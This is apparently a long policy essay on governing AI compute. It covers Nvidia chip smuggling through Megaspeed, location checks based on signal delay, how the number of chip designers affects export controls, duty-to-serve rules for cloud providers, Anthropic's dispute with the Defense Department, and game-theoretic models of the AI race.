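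Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented example of how hard it is to control who gets AI chips. McGuire, relying partly on *The New York Times*, recounts that its ownership moved to a new Singaporean company three weeks after the Commerce Department barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after the transfer, in November 2023. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centres. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because on paper it was Singaporean. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts its contracts at $13.3 billion, based on documents.

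Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Aivres could buy the chips without a licence because the export controls don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But he publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, saying the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times,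 *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Nvidia announced on November 30 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps check the identity and location of its products for government audits. The software uses data from the server and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

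Delay works as evidence because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply has to make the trip both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal arrive faster. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, because otherwise an ordinary computer in Singapore could send the reply instead.

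A chip that is switched off can't respond, and Huang testified that chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. He added that Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes. Inspectors are therefore still needed, at least until every chip is running.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if they were all Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, they would make up only 1.6% of the computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't explain whether older chips must join. It adds that the tool cannot shut chips down remotely.

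### One designer or four

Safety researchers might fear that more competition in chip design would make all this harder. To test that, suppose TSMC makes 4 million advanced AI chips a year, either all for one designer or a million for each of four, and that smugglers get 2% of the chips in both cases.

| | One designer | Four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for officials to count at TSMC | 4 million | 4 million |
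| Product lines to compare with performance limits | 1 | 4 |
| Location systems to audit | 1 | 4 |
| Smuggled chips | 80,000 of one kind | 20,000 of each of four kinds |
| Supply lost if officials suspend one designer | All of it | A quarter |

**Performance limits.** The main American export limit uses "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, and a lower cut-off applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The same formula applies to every chip designer, so officials wouldn't need a new rule for four designers.

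They would have more designs to examine, though, and more engineers would be looking for gaps in the formula. Nvidia's H20, which it made for China, scores only about 2,400 but has faster memory than the original H100. It trains models slowly but runs them well. Four companies might find more designs like this than one company would, but Nvidia had already made two other chips to fit the 2022 limits, so a government would have to keep revising its limits either way for them to work.

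The cost of four location-checking systems is not a serious obstacle. If each designer spent $50 million a year on its own system, the cost per chip would rise from $12.50 to $50, on a chip that sells for about $30,000. Other designers may already have the technology. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent, tracks its own TPUs across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

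Nvidia has made its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A small cloud company can hardly refuse while Nvidia has about 90% of the market. If four designers had equal shares, the same company could buy from whichever one checked least, and each designer would worry about losing sales by being strict. The fear that competition would weaken tracking is therefore justified where tracking is voluntary, but much less so if the law requires the same checks of every designer.

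Chips are smuggled mainly through server makers, resellers and clouds, and there would be just as many of these companies with four chip designers. A company like Aivres could buy from all four. But the smuggled chips would be harder to use together. In 68 days, 80,000 smuggled H100s could finish the training run that Heim and colleagues describe, while a group of 20,000 would need nine months. Engineers can combine different chips in one training run, but doing so is awkward and wastes some of the chips' speed.

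Having more chip designers would also make another case like Sophgo's harder to spot. An order from an unknown company stands out when nearly all large AI chips come from a handful of well-known ones. About 150 companies are developing AI chips, so TSMC already has to tell genuine start-ups from fronts, and stronger competition would give it more unfamiliar customers to check.

A single chip designer is easier to supervise than several, but harder to punish. If officials suspended its export licences, all sales abroad would stop, and American allies, investors and cloud companies would protest at once. If there were four designers, suspending one would mainly hurt that designer, because its customers could switch to another's chips or wait for them. The threat of suspension would therefore be more believable.

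The fear looks exaggerated if all four designers use TSMC. Officials would have more work but better leverage, and they could still count the chips at the factory. If new designers used different factories, however, nobody could count the chips in one place. Samsung and Intel already want this business.

### Nvidia's influence over the controls

Antimonopoly scholars would say the comparison leaves out politics. A government can control chips through a dominant company, but the company can use its money and importance to get the controls removed.

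The Trump administration changed its policy on AI chip sales to China several times in 2025. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and reversed itself in July, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December the president allowed sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the government's measure, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, according to the Washington Examiner, which cites a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources.

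In May 2025, eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require designers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he had originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft that CSIS describes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* does not require an off switch, exempts consumer hardware, and leaves measures such as slowing a chip down for later study.

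In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, so the association was doubting a kind of technology that one of its members already offered. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, also quotes Nvidia calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s.

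The bill is more flexible than the association's complaint suggests, because it would let a designer verify chips' locations by inspecting facilities, getting statements from customers or exchanging signals with the chips. Customer statements are by far the weakest method because they depend on the customer's honesty, and Megaspeed would presumably have signed one.

Huang had also insisted there was "no evidence" of diversion. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang testified that he had given $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, which does not prove that the money bought a decision.

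Nvidia's size may matter more than its donations. When Huang lost his job in November, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Trump supported his return and acknowledged that a falling stock market was one reason. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump phoned Huang twice during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance offered Nvidia's board access to officials who could reassure it. An official deciding whether to suspend Nvidia's licences would have to consider that kind of support.

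Nvidia doesn't always get the export rules it wants. Its Blackwell chips still cannot be exported to China, and the November rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and restricts remote rental by Chinese companies. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would put the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months. Nvidia now supports a law to back up the rental rules and says it trusts Congress to set limits on exports. But it took a scandal to get this far, and hundreds of thousands of chips may have moved in the meantime, though nobody has published a reliable count.

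Four chip designers would each have less incentive to lobby than a single designer, but they could still lobby together. Suppose that opening the Chinese market completely is worth $20 billion a year in profit, and that a $100 million campaign raises the chance of it by one percentage point. A single designer would gain $200 million on average, so it would pay for the campaign. Each of four equal designers would gain only $50 million, so none would pay for it alone. But they could pay $25 million each through a trade association, such as the existing Semiconductor Industry Association. Competition would probably also lower the profit at stake, which would weaken the incentive to lobby without removing it.

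Companies with different interests are a better safeguard than a larger number of similar ones. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft, which wanted the chips, supported it. Nvidia prevailed when Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, but officials had still heard from a large company that knew the industry and disagreed with Nvidia.

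### How each remedy would affect oversight

A lawsuit over Nvidia's conduct would be slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020 and got a judge's decision on remedies in September 2025. On that timetable, a case filed now would bring a remedy in late 2031. The department can act sooner on the Hugging Face purchase because it can sue to block the deal before it closes.

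The mildest remedy is a set of conduct terms, which could forbid Nvidia to punish customers who buy rival chips or to make loans conditional on buying Nvidia's. Most such terms would not affect export controls, but a broadly worded one could. An order that bans Nvidia from attaching conditions to its supply could also stop it from requiring a cloud company to install Fleet Intelligence, unless the judge exempts conditions that serve export controls. The Chinese case shows that a duty to supply chips can conflict badly with a duty to withhold them.

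Ending Nvidia's loans to neoclouds might help oversight, because fewer thinly funded companies would probably be buying huge numbers of chips. But it would also make Amazon, Microsoft and Google relatively stronger, which antimonopoly scholars do not want.

Blocking the Hugging Face deal would not affect chip controls, because Hugging Face distributes models and data. Control of its website does matter for openly released models, though. The department could also allow the deal but turn Nvidia's assurance that Hugging Face will work with rival chips and clouds into a binding promise.

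The Groq deal is more relevant. Groq's original chip stored its data in on-chip memory, so it needed no high-bandwidth memory, and it was made by GlobalFoundries instead of TSMC. If Groq had stayed independent and succeeded, customers would have had a product that avoided two of the chokepoints. That would have helped competition but slightly weakened control over AI chips. The effect would have been limited, because running one large model took hundreds of Groq's chips and they weren't designed for training.

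Software interoperability could have the largest effect. Most AI developers write programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes work. Nvidia's licence terms restrict translating them. A regulator could strike out those restrictions or make Nvidia publish what rivals need for compatibility. Either change would help Google, AMD and start-ups win customers, but it would also help Huawei, whose chips no American rule can track, and make a mixed collection of smuggled chips easier to use together.

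On the other hand, CUDA is central to Nvidia's case for selling to China. Huang has long argued that China's developers should depend on American technology, and that a ban drives them to Huawei. If their programs ran equally well on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, they would depend little on Nvidia, and there would be one less reason to relax export controls. Chinese developers are already adapting their software to Huawei's chips, and AI coding agents make this easier, so interoperability might only speed up the shift. The main limit would still be how many chips Huawei can make, which depends on lithography and memory.

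Divestiture wouldn't produce the four designers in the comparison, because Nvidia's chip business rests on one family of designs and one software system, and there is no obvious way to split it into equal competitors. Four strong designers are more likely to emerge through the growth of Google, Amazon and AMD. A court could more easily order Nvidia to sell its stakes in AI developers or the networking business it gained by buying Mellanox. One of those developers is Reflection AI, which makes open models. Nvidia is in talks to buy the company or invest more in it.

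Either sale would probably help oversight slightly or leave it unchanged. A separate networking company would have its own records of who was buying equipment for very large clusters, which officials could compare with Nvidia's. A chip designer with no shares in its customers would have less to lose by reporting one of them.

### Measuring what more designers would change

The most useful missing number is how many of each designer's chips are unaccounted for. McGuire calls this the most important question for the hearings and thinks Huang's answers were evasive. He wants investigators to use the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips each data centre received. If they did the same for AMD and Google, they could calculate the share of each designer's chips that is unaccounted for. Smugglers prefer Nvidia's chips because of CUDA, so investigators would have to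 compare chips sold through the same resellers in the same countries.

Google now supplies its TPUs to outsiders. If a noticeable share of the TPUs that leave its data centres goes missing over the next two years, despite Google's tracking, that will show that each new seller creates another way for chips to escape control.

Researchers could use Nvidia's own tracking requirement to test whether customers leave suppliers with strict checks, because it applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to American ones. Suppose Nvidia's share of purchases fell from 90% to 75% among the foreign neoclouds and only from 90% to 87% among the American ones. The extra 12-point drop would suggest that some buyers were avoiding the checks, and Congress would need to require them of every chip designer before it encouraged more competition. If Nvidia's share changed by similar amounts in both groups,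 there would be much less reason to worry that buyers were avoiding the checks. Researchers would have to allow for the licences that the November rule requires in five countries, but those apply to every designer's chips and so should affect Nvidia's share less than total purchases.

Evidence about lobbying is harder to get because American companies must disclose which bills they lobby on and how much they spend, but not which side they take. Congress could ask Nvidia, AMD and Google to state in writing whether they can verify the location of their chips and whether they support a law requiring it. If only Nvidia objected, that would support the view that its dominance is the problem. If all three objected, splitting up the market would be unlikely to protect export controls.

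## Serving every customer and screening dangerous ones

Nvidia can't obey both China's order to supply Chinese customers fairly and America's ban on selling them its best chips. A single country could create the same conflict by telling cloud companies both to serve everyone and to turn away dangerous customers. Older utilities handled both duties, mostly because the duty to serve was never absolute.

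### When a carrier could refuse

Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) traces exceptions to the duty to serve everyone, from medieval inns to social media. English and American courts required innkeepers, ferries and other carriers to accept all customers, but excused them if they had no room, if the customer wouldn't pay, or if the customer or the goods were dangerous. Past conduct could also justify refusal. In 1837 a court let an innkeeper exclude a coach driver who was often in fights. But according to a 1911 treatise, a carrier couldn't refuse people merely for being disagreeable or "immoral".

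| Ground for refusal | AI version | How a supplier could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| No room | All chips are rented | Reserve chips for its own models first |
| No payment | A developer misses its bills | Demand huge deposits from rivals |
| Danger to others | A customer wants help with a pathogen | Exaggerate the risk |
| Past misconduct | An earlier job broke the rules | Treat a trivial breach as serious |
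| Harm to the carrier's business | A rival is winning customers | Refuse any competitor |

Letting a provider refuse customers who intend to injure its business would defeat the purpose of an equal-access duty. In 1835 a steamboat company that had a deal with a coach line refused a passenger who planned to sell rides on a competing line to the others on board. Justice Joseph Story said a carrier could exclude people who broke its reasonable regulations. A New Hampshire court later listed an intention to injure the owners' business among the excuses for refusal. If Congress copied the old exceptions word for word, Google could refuse to serve Anthropic, which is trying to take customers from Gemini.

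A more helpful case involves the Postmaster General, who stopped all mail to an investment company and its officers, saying they ran an illegal lottery. A federal court agreed that the Post Office could exclude fraudulent mail, but not that it could cut someone off from all mail without due process. For AI, that would mean blocking a dangerous job before banning the customer. Cloud companies aren't well equipped for this, since in 2024 they could easily shut down a whole account but could not easily shut down an individual model.

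Legislatures have sometimes decided for suppliers whom they must serve or refuse. Airlines must refuse passengers who won't go through security, while Massachusetts forbids energy companies to cut off electricity in the coldest months even when customers haven't paid, as The Regulatory Review's *Social Media Deplatforming* notes. Sitaraman's main conclusion is that some exclusion is inevitable, so the important questions are who writes the rules and how a customer can contest a refusal.

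### Who has to screen customers now

American law requires some screening of customers for AI compute, but the screening depends more on their nationality than on what they plan to do. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, advised that the controls didn't cover providing cloud computing. It repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

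The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap by controlling the chips, without declaring that rental is an export. Anyone who exports an AI chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, or 300 Blackwells.

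A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny for training. It would take more than ten years to finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though it could run a finished model for a great many users. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The low threshold suits that purpose, but a safety regulator looking for dangerous training runs would set it much higher.

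Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading chips across several linked data centres, because the threshold applies to the combined total. Nor can they buy chips for one purpose and later rent them to Chinese companies without a licence. In May, BIS had told genuine data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop existing services. Operators above the threshold now have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator can't safely avoid asking. It may well refuse some Chinese customers it could lawfully serve, to stay clear of the threshold.

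Chips sold to China itself come with similar conditions. Since January, exporters who want a licence for chips like Nvidia's H200 have had to show customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

None of this would catch an American or a Norwegian who wanted to train a dangerous model. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have come a little closer by requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained very capable models. The reporting requirement came from the Biden order that President Trump revoked, but the identity checks come from an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, which apparently still stands. The department could still finish the identity-check part of the rule, though there is no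 sign that it has.

Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have an equivalent for AI compute. Their sanctions laws forbid cloud companies from serving listed people and firms, so the companies have to check names. But a customer who isn't on a list could apparently rent 60,000 chips in either place without anyone having to ask what the chips were for.

### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

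The safety argument for this is good. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the user intends to fix it or exploit it, so the developer has to consider who is asking. If it offered every customer the same version, it would either hamper defenders or help attackers.

Tiers also make favouritism easy. A developer that sells security tools could use the application process to keep competitors on the weaker version. A regulator could look for restrictions that have nothing to do with danger. If Mythos were faster at ordinary office work, or had come out three months before Fable, biological risk would be a poor explanation for the difference. Anthropic released both on the same day, which supports the view that the restrictions are about safety.

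The approvals need closer monitoring than the tiers. If a developer approved 80 out of 100 qualified security firms that didn't compete with it but only 40 out of 100 similar firms that did, it would need to explain the difference.

AI developers probably shouldn't decide which laboratories are legitimate, just as pharmacists don't decide who counts as a doctor. An outside body could accredit laboratories and security firms, and every developer would have to accept its decisions. A start-up could then apply once, instead of separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each developer knows its own model best, so it should still choose which abilities to restrict, provided someone can review the choice.

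### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The best-documented refusal in AI involved the US Defense Department, which was neither a rival nor an anonymous customer. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans and couldn't see directly how the department used the model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

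In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans.

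Anthropic refused, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the department move to another supplier. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors couldn't do any business with the company. A formal designation followed on March 3. In an April 8 order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), three appeals judges in Washington called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" for the designation.

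Two courts have since ruled on separate designations under different laws. On August 27 the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work.

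Anthropic's motive didn't matter to the majority, which said the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

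On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

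A duty to serve might not have settled this dispute. It would have required Anthropic to give the department the same terms as similar customers, and there is no sign that Anthropic allowed anyone else to use Claude for either purpose. Carriers had to treat customers alike, but they had to carry only the kinds of goods they offered to carry.

The department could reply that any supplier can disguise a refusal as a limit on its product. A regulator would then have to ask whether each ban rested on a recognised ground. Anthropic couldn't rely on unlawful use, since the department wanted only lawful uses. Danger is a good ground for the weapons ban, because Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough and that mistakes could be grave. The surveillance ban is harder to defend on this ground. Anthropic raised a reliability concern when it said that Claude might collect more about Americans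 than its user intended, but it also argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. That may well be true, but it is an objection to the law, and a carrier usually couldn't refuse a lawful customer on moral grounds.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the Washington case, says a company may decline the department's business but shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A strict duty to serve would take away even the right to decline, giving the government more power over AI developers than Thayer asks for. Congress would be wise to exempt military contracts from any such duty.

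### A combined rule

For everyone else, Congress could combine the duty to serve and the duty to refuse in a rule like this:

1. A large cloud company or frontier developer serves every customer, including its own businesses, on published terms.
2. It may refuse only for non-payment, lack of capacity under a published way of sharing it out, unlawful use, failed identity checks, or a specific risk of serious harm to other people. Competing with the supplier is never a reason.
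3. Customers of any nationality who want more than 1,000 H100-equivalents have to prove who owns and controls them. If they can't, the supplier has to refuse.
4. The supplier restricts a dangerous use before it bans a customer.
5. It gives written reasons within five days, and an outside body confirms or overturns the refusal within 30.
6. A supplier that makes the required checks isn't liable for what the customer does later. One that invents a risk pays the customer's losses.

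The identity check wouldn't burden small customers. Renting 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $26 million a year, and a company that can afford that can produce its ownership records.

Congress would also have to decide whether one supplier's refusal should bind the others. Heim and colleagues want providers to share information. Sharing makes dangerous customers easier to stop but makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose there are five suppliers, and each supplier's check catches 90% of dangerous customers but wrongly rejects 2% of honest ones. The table assumes that the checks are independent and that rejected customers try every supplier.

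| Arrangement | Dangerous customers shut out, of 10 | Honest customers shut out, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier decides alone | 6 | 0 |
| All follow one shared check | 9 | 200 |
| Any supplier's refusal binds all | 10 | 960 |

One shared check with a quick appeal looks like the best of these options. Requiring every supplier to turn away anyone whom one supplier has refused would exclude one more dangerous customer, but also 760 more honest ones. It would also let Google get a rival banned from Amazon's cloud.

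### Three customers

Suppose a rival developer asks Google for 60,000 H100s for 90 days, and Google refuses because the finished model might help with cyberattacks. That is a recognised ground for refusal, so the outside body would check whether Google had held Gemini's last training run to the same standard. If Google had trained a similar model with no extra precautions, the refusal would fail. If Google had tested Gemini for this danger and the rival had no plans to test its own model, Google could insist that it do so.

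The rule works less well on timing. Reserving the chips during a 30-day review would cost about $130 million in lost rent, and releasing them could leave the rival with no chips to rent if it won the review. Letting the training start would cost less. A model a third of the way through training is usually much less dangerous than a finished one, and Google could withhold the weights until the review ended.

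The second customer is a company registered last month that offers to pay in advance for 20,000 H100s but won't name its owners. Under the third clause, the supplier has to refuse. A better-prepared buyer would have paperwork, as Megaspeed did, or would split the order among 21 companies with about 950 chips each. A cloud company could notice if those companies trained one model together, because their chips would have to exchange a great deal of data, but it would have little to notice if they ran separate copies of a finished model.

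The third is a start-up of 12 scientists who design vaccines. It wants to rent 200 chips from Google and, if Google offered tiers like Anthropic's, to use the less restricted version of Google's model. Google's parent, Alphabet, also owns a drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, so Alphabet could gain from turning the start-up away. Google would have to rent it the chips, because the order is small and there is no specific risk. To use the model, the start-up would need accreditation, which might require a named responsible scientist, approval from a biosafety committee and a record of every request. Google could still block work on a short list of pathogens. If the vaccine were for one of those pathogens, the outside body would have to decide, and it would need its own biologists to decide sensibly.

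### Where the rule fails

Without the sixth clause, a supplier would probably refuse the start-up. Suppose the start-up brings in $100,000 of profit a year, and one such customer in 100,000 causes a disaster that costs the supplier $20 billion. The expected loss per customer is $200,000, so the supplier would be better off refusing all of them, although 99,999 in 100,000 are harmless. Protection from liability solves that problem but leaves the supplier with little reason to check more carefully than the rule requires.

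Accreditation also can't reveal what someone intends. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would have passed almost any credential check. Logging his requests might have helped, but only if someone had read the log in time.

Giving written reasons for refusal is also difficult, because a dangerous customer can learn what to hide from very precise reasons, and evidence from an intelligence agency may have to stay secret. Some exception for urgent or secret cases is probably unavoidable, and it could easily grow. In Anthropic's case, the Washington court accepted that the department could exclude the company first and hear its objections afterwards because it needed to move quickly.

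The rule is weakest when the supplier is also the dangerous customer. Google has no reason to refuse to host Gemini's next training run, and the Gemini team would be unlikely to appeal a refusal. The outside body would therefore need the power to inspect a supplier's own projects without waiting for a complaint.

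## How industry structure affects the race between developers

Competition may discourage developers from being careful. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model can lose customers to one that doesn't, while a disaster would hurt both of them and everyone else. Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Researchers who build mathematical models of the race mostly find that having fewer developers would be safer, though their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

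### The original race model

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

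A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

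| Each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, low µ | Chance of disaster, high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)<sup>n</sup>/((n + 1)µ<sup>n</sup>) |
| Everyone's capability | Leader's lead over the second team, divided by e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)<sup>n+1</sup>/(e(n + 1)µ<sup>n</sup>) |

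If two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its level to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. These cancel out, so the team has no reason to change. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so it loses less by cutting safety, and the safety level falls to 0.2.

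The next table applies the formulas to two and five teams.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Disaster if teams know nothing | Know only their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Once they know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

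### What changes the answer

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two countries. The chance that a country with score *k*<sub>1</sub> beats one with score *k*<sub>2</sub> is:

exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>))

A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10. The race is usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. When small leads aren't decisive, the race is safer if both countries know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, because countries that learn they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

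Letting developers respond to each other over time makes a bigger difference. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research without any government requiring it. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

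For example, suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety. Both would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a constant disaster risk above 10% a year. Each might still race if it expected the other to. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The case for openness is much stronger here than in the original model.

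In *The Suicide Region*, Tan is less hopeful about restraint between the United States and China, because waiting loses its value if a rival's accident would also ruin the country that waited.

The race also depends on the winner taking customers from everyone else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that if access to a language model doesn't let one firm drive out its competitors, each firm's safety spending is roughly independent of what the others spend. That condition seems to fit many AI applications, but it fits the frontier less well, where developers expect being first to be very valuable.

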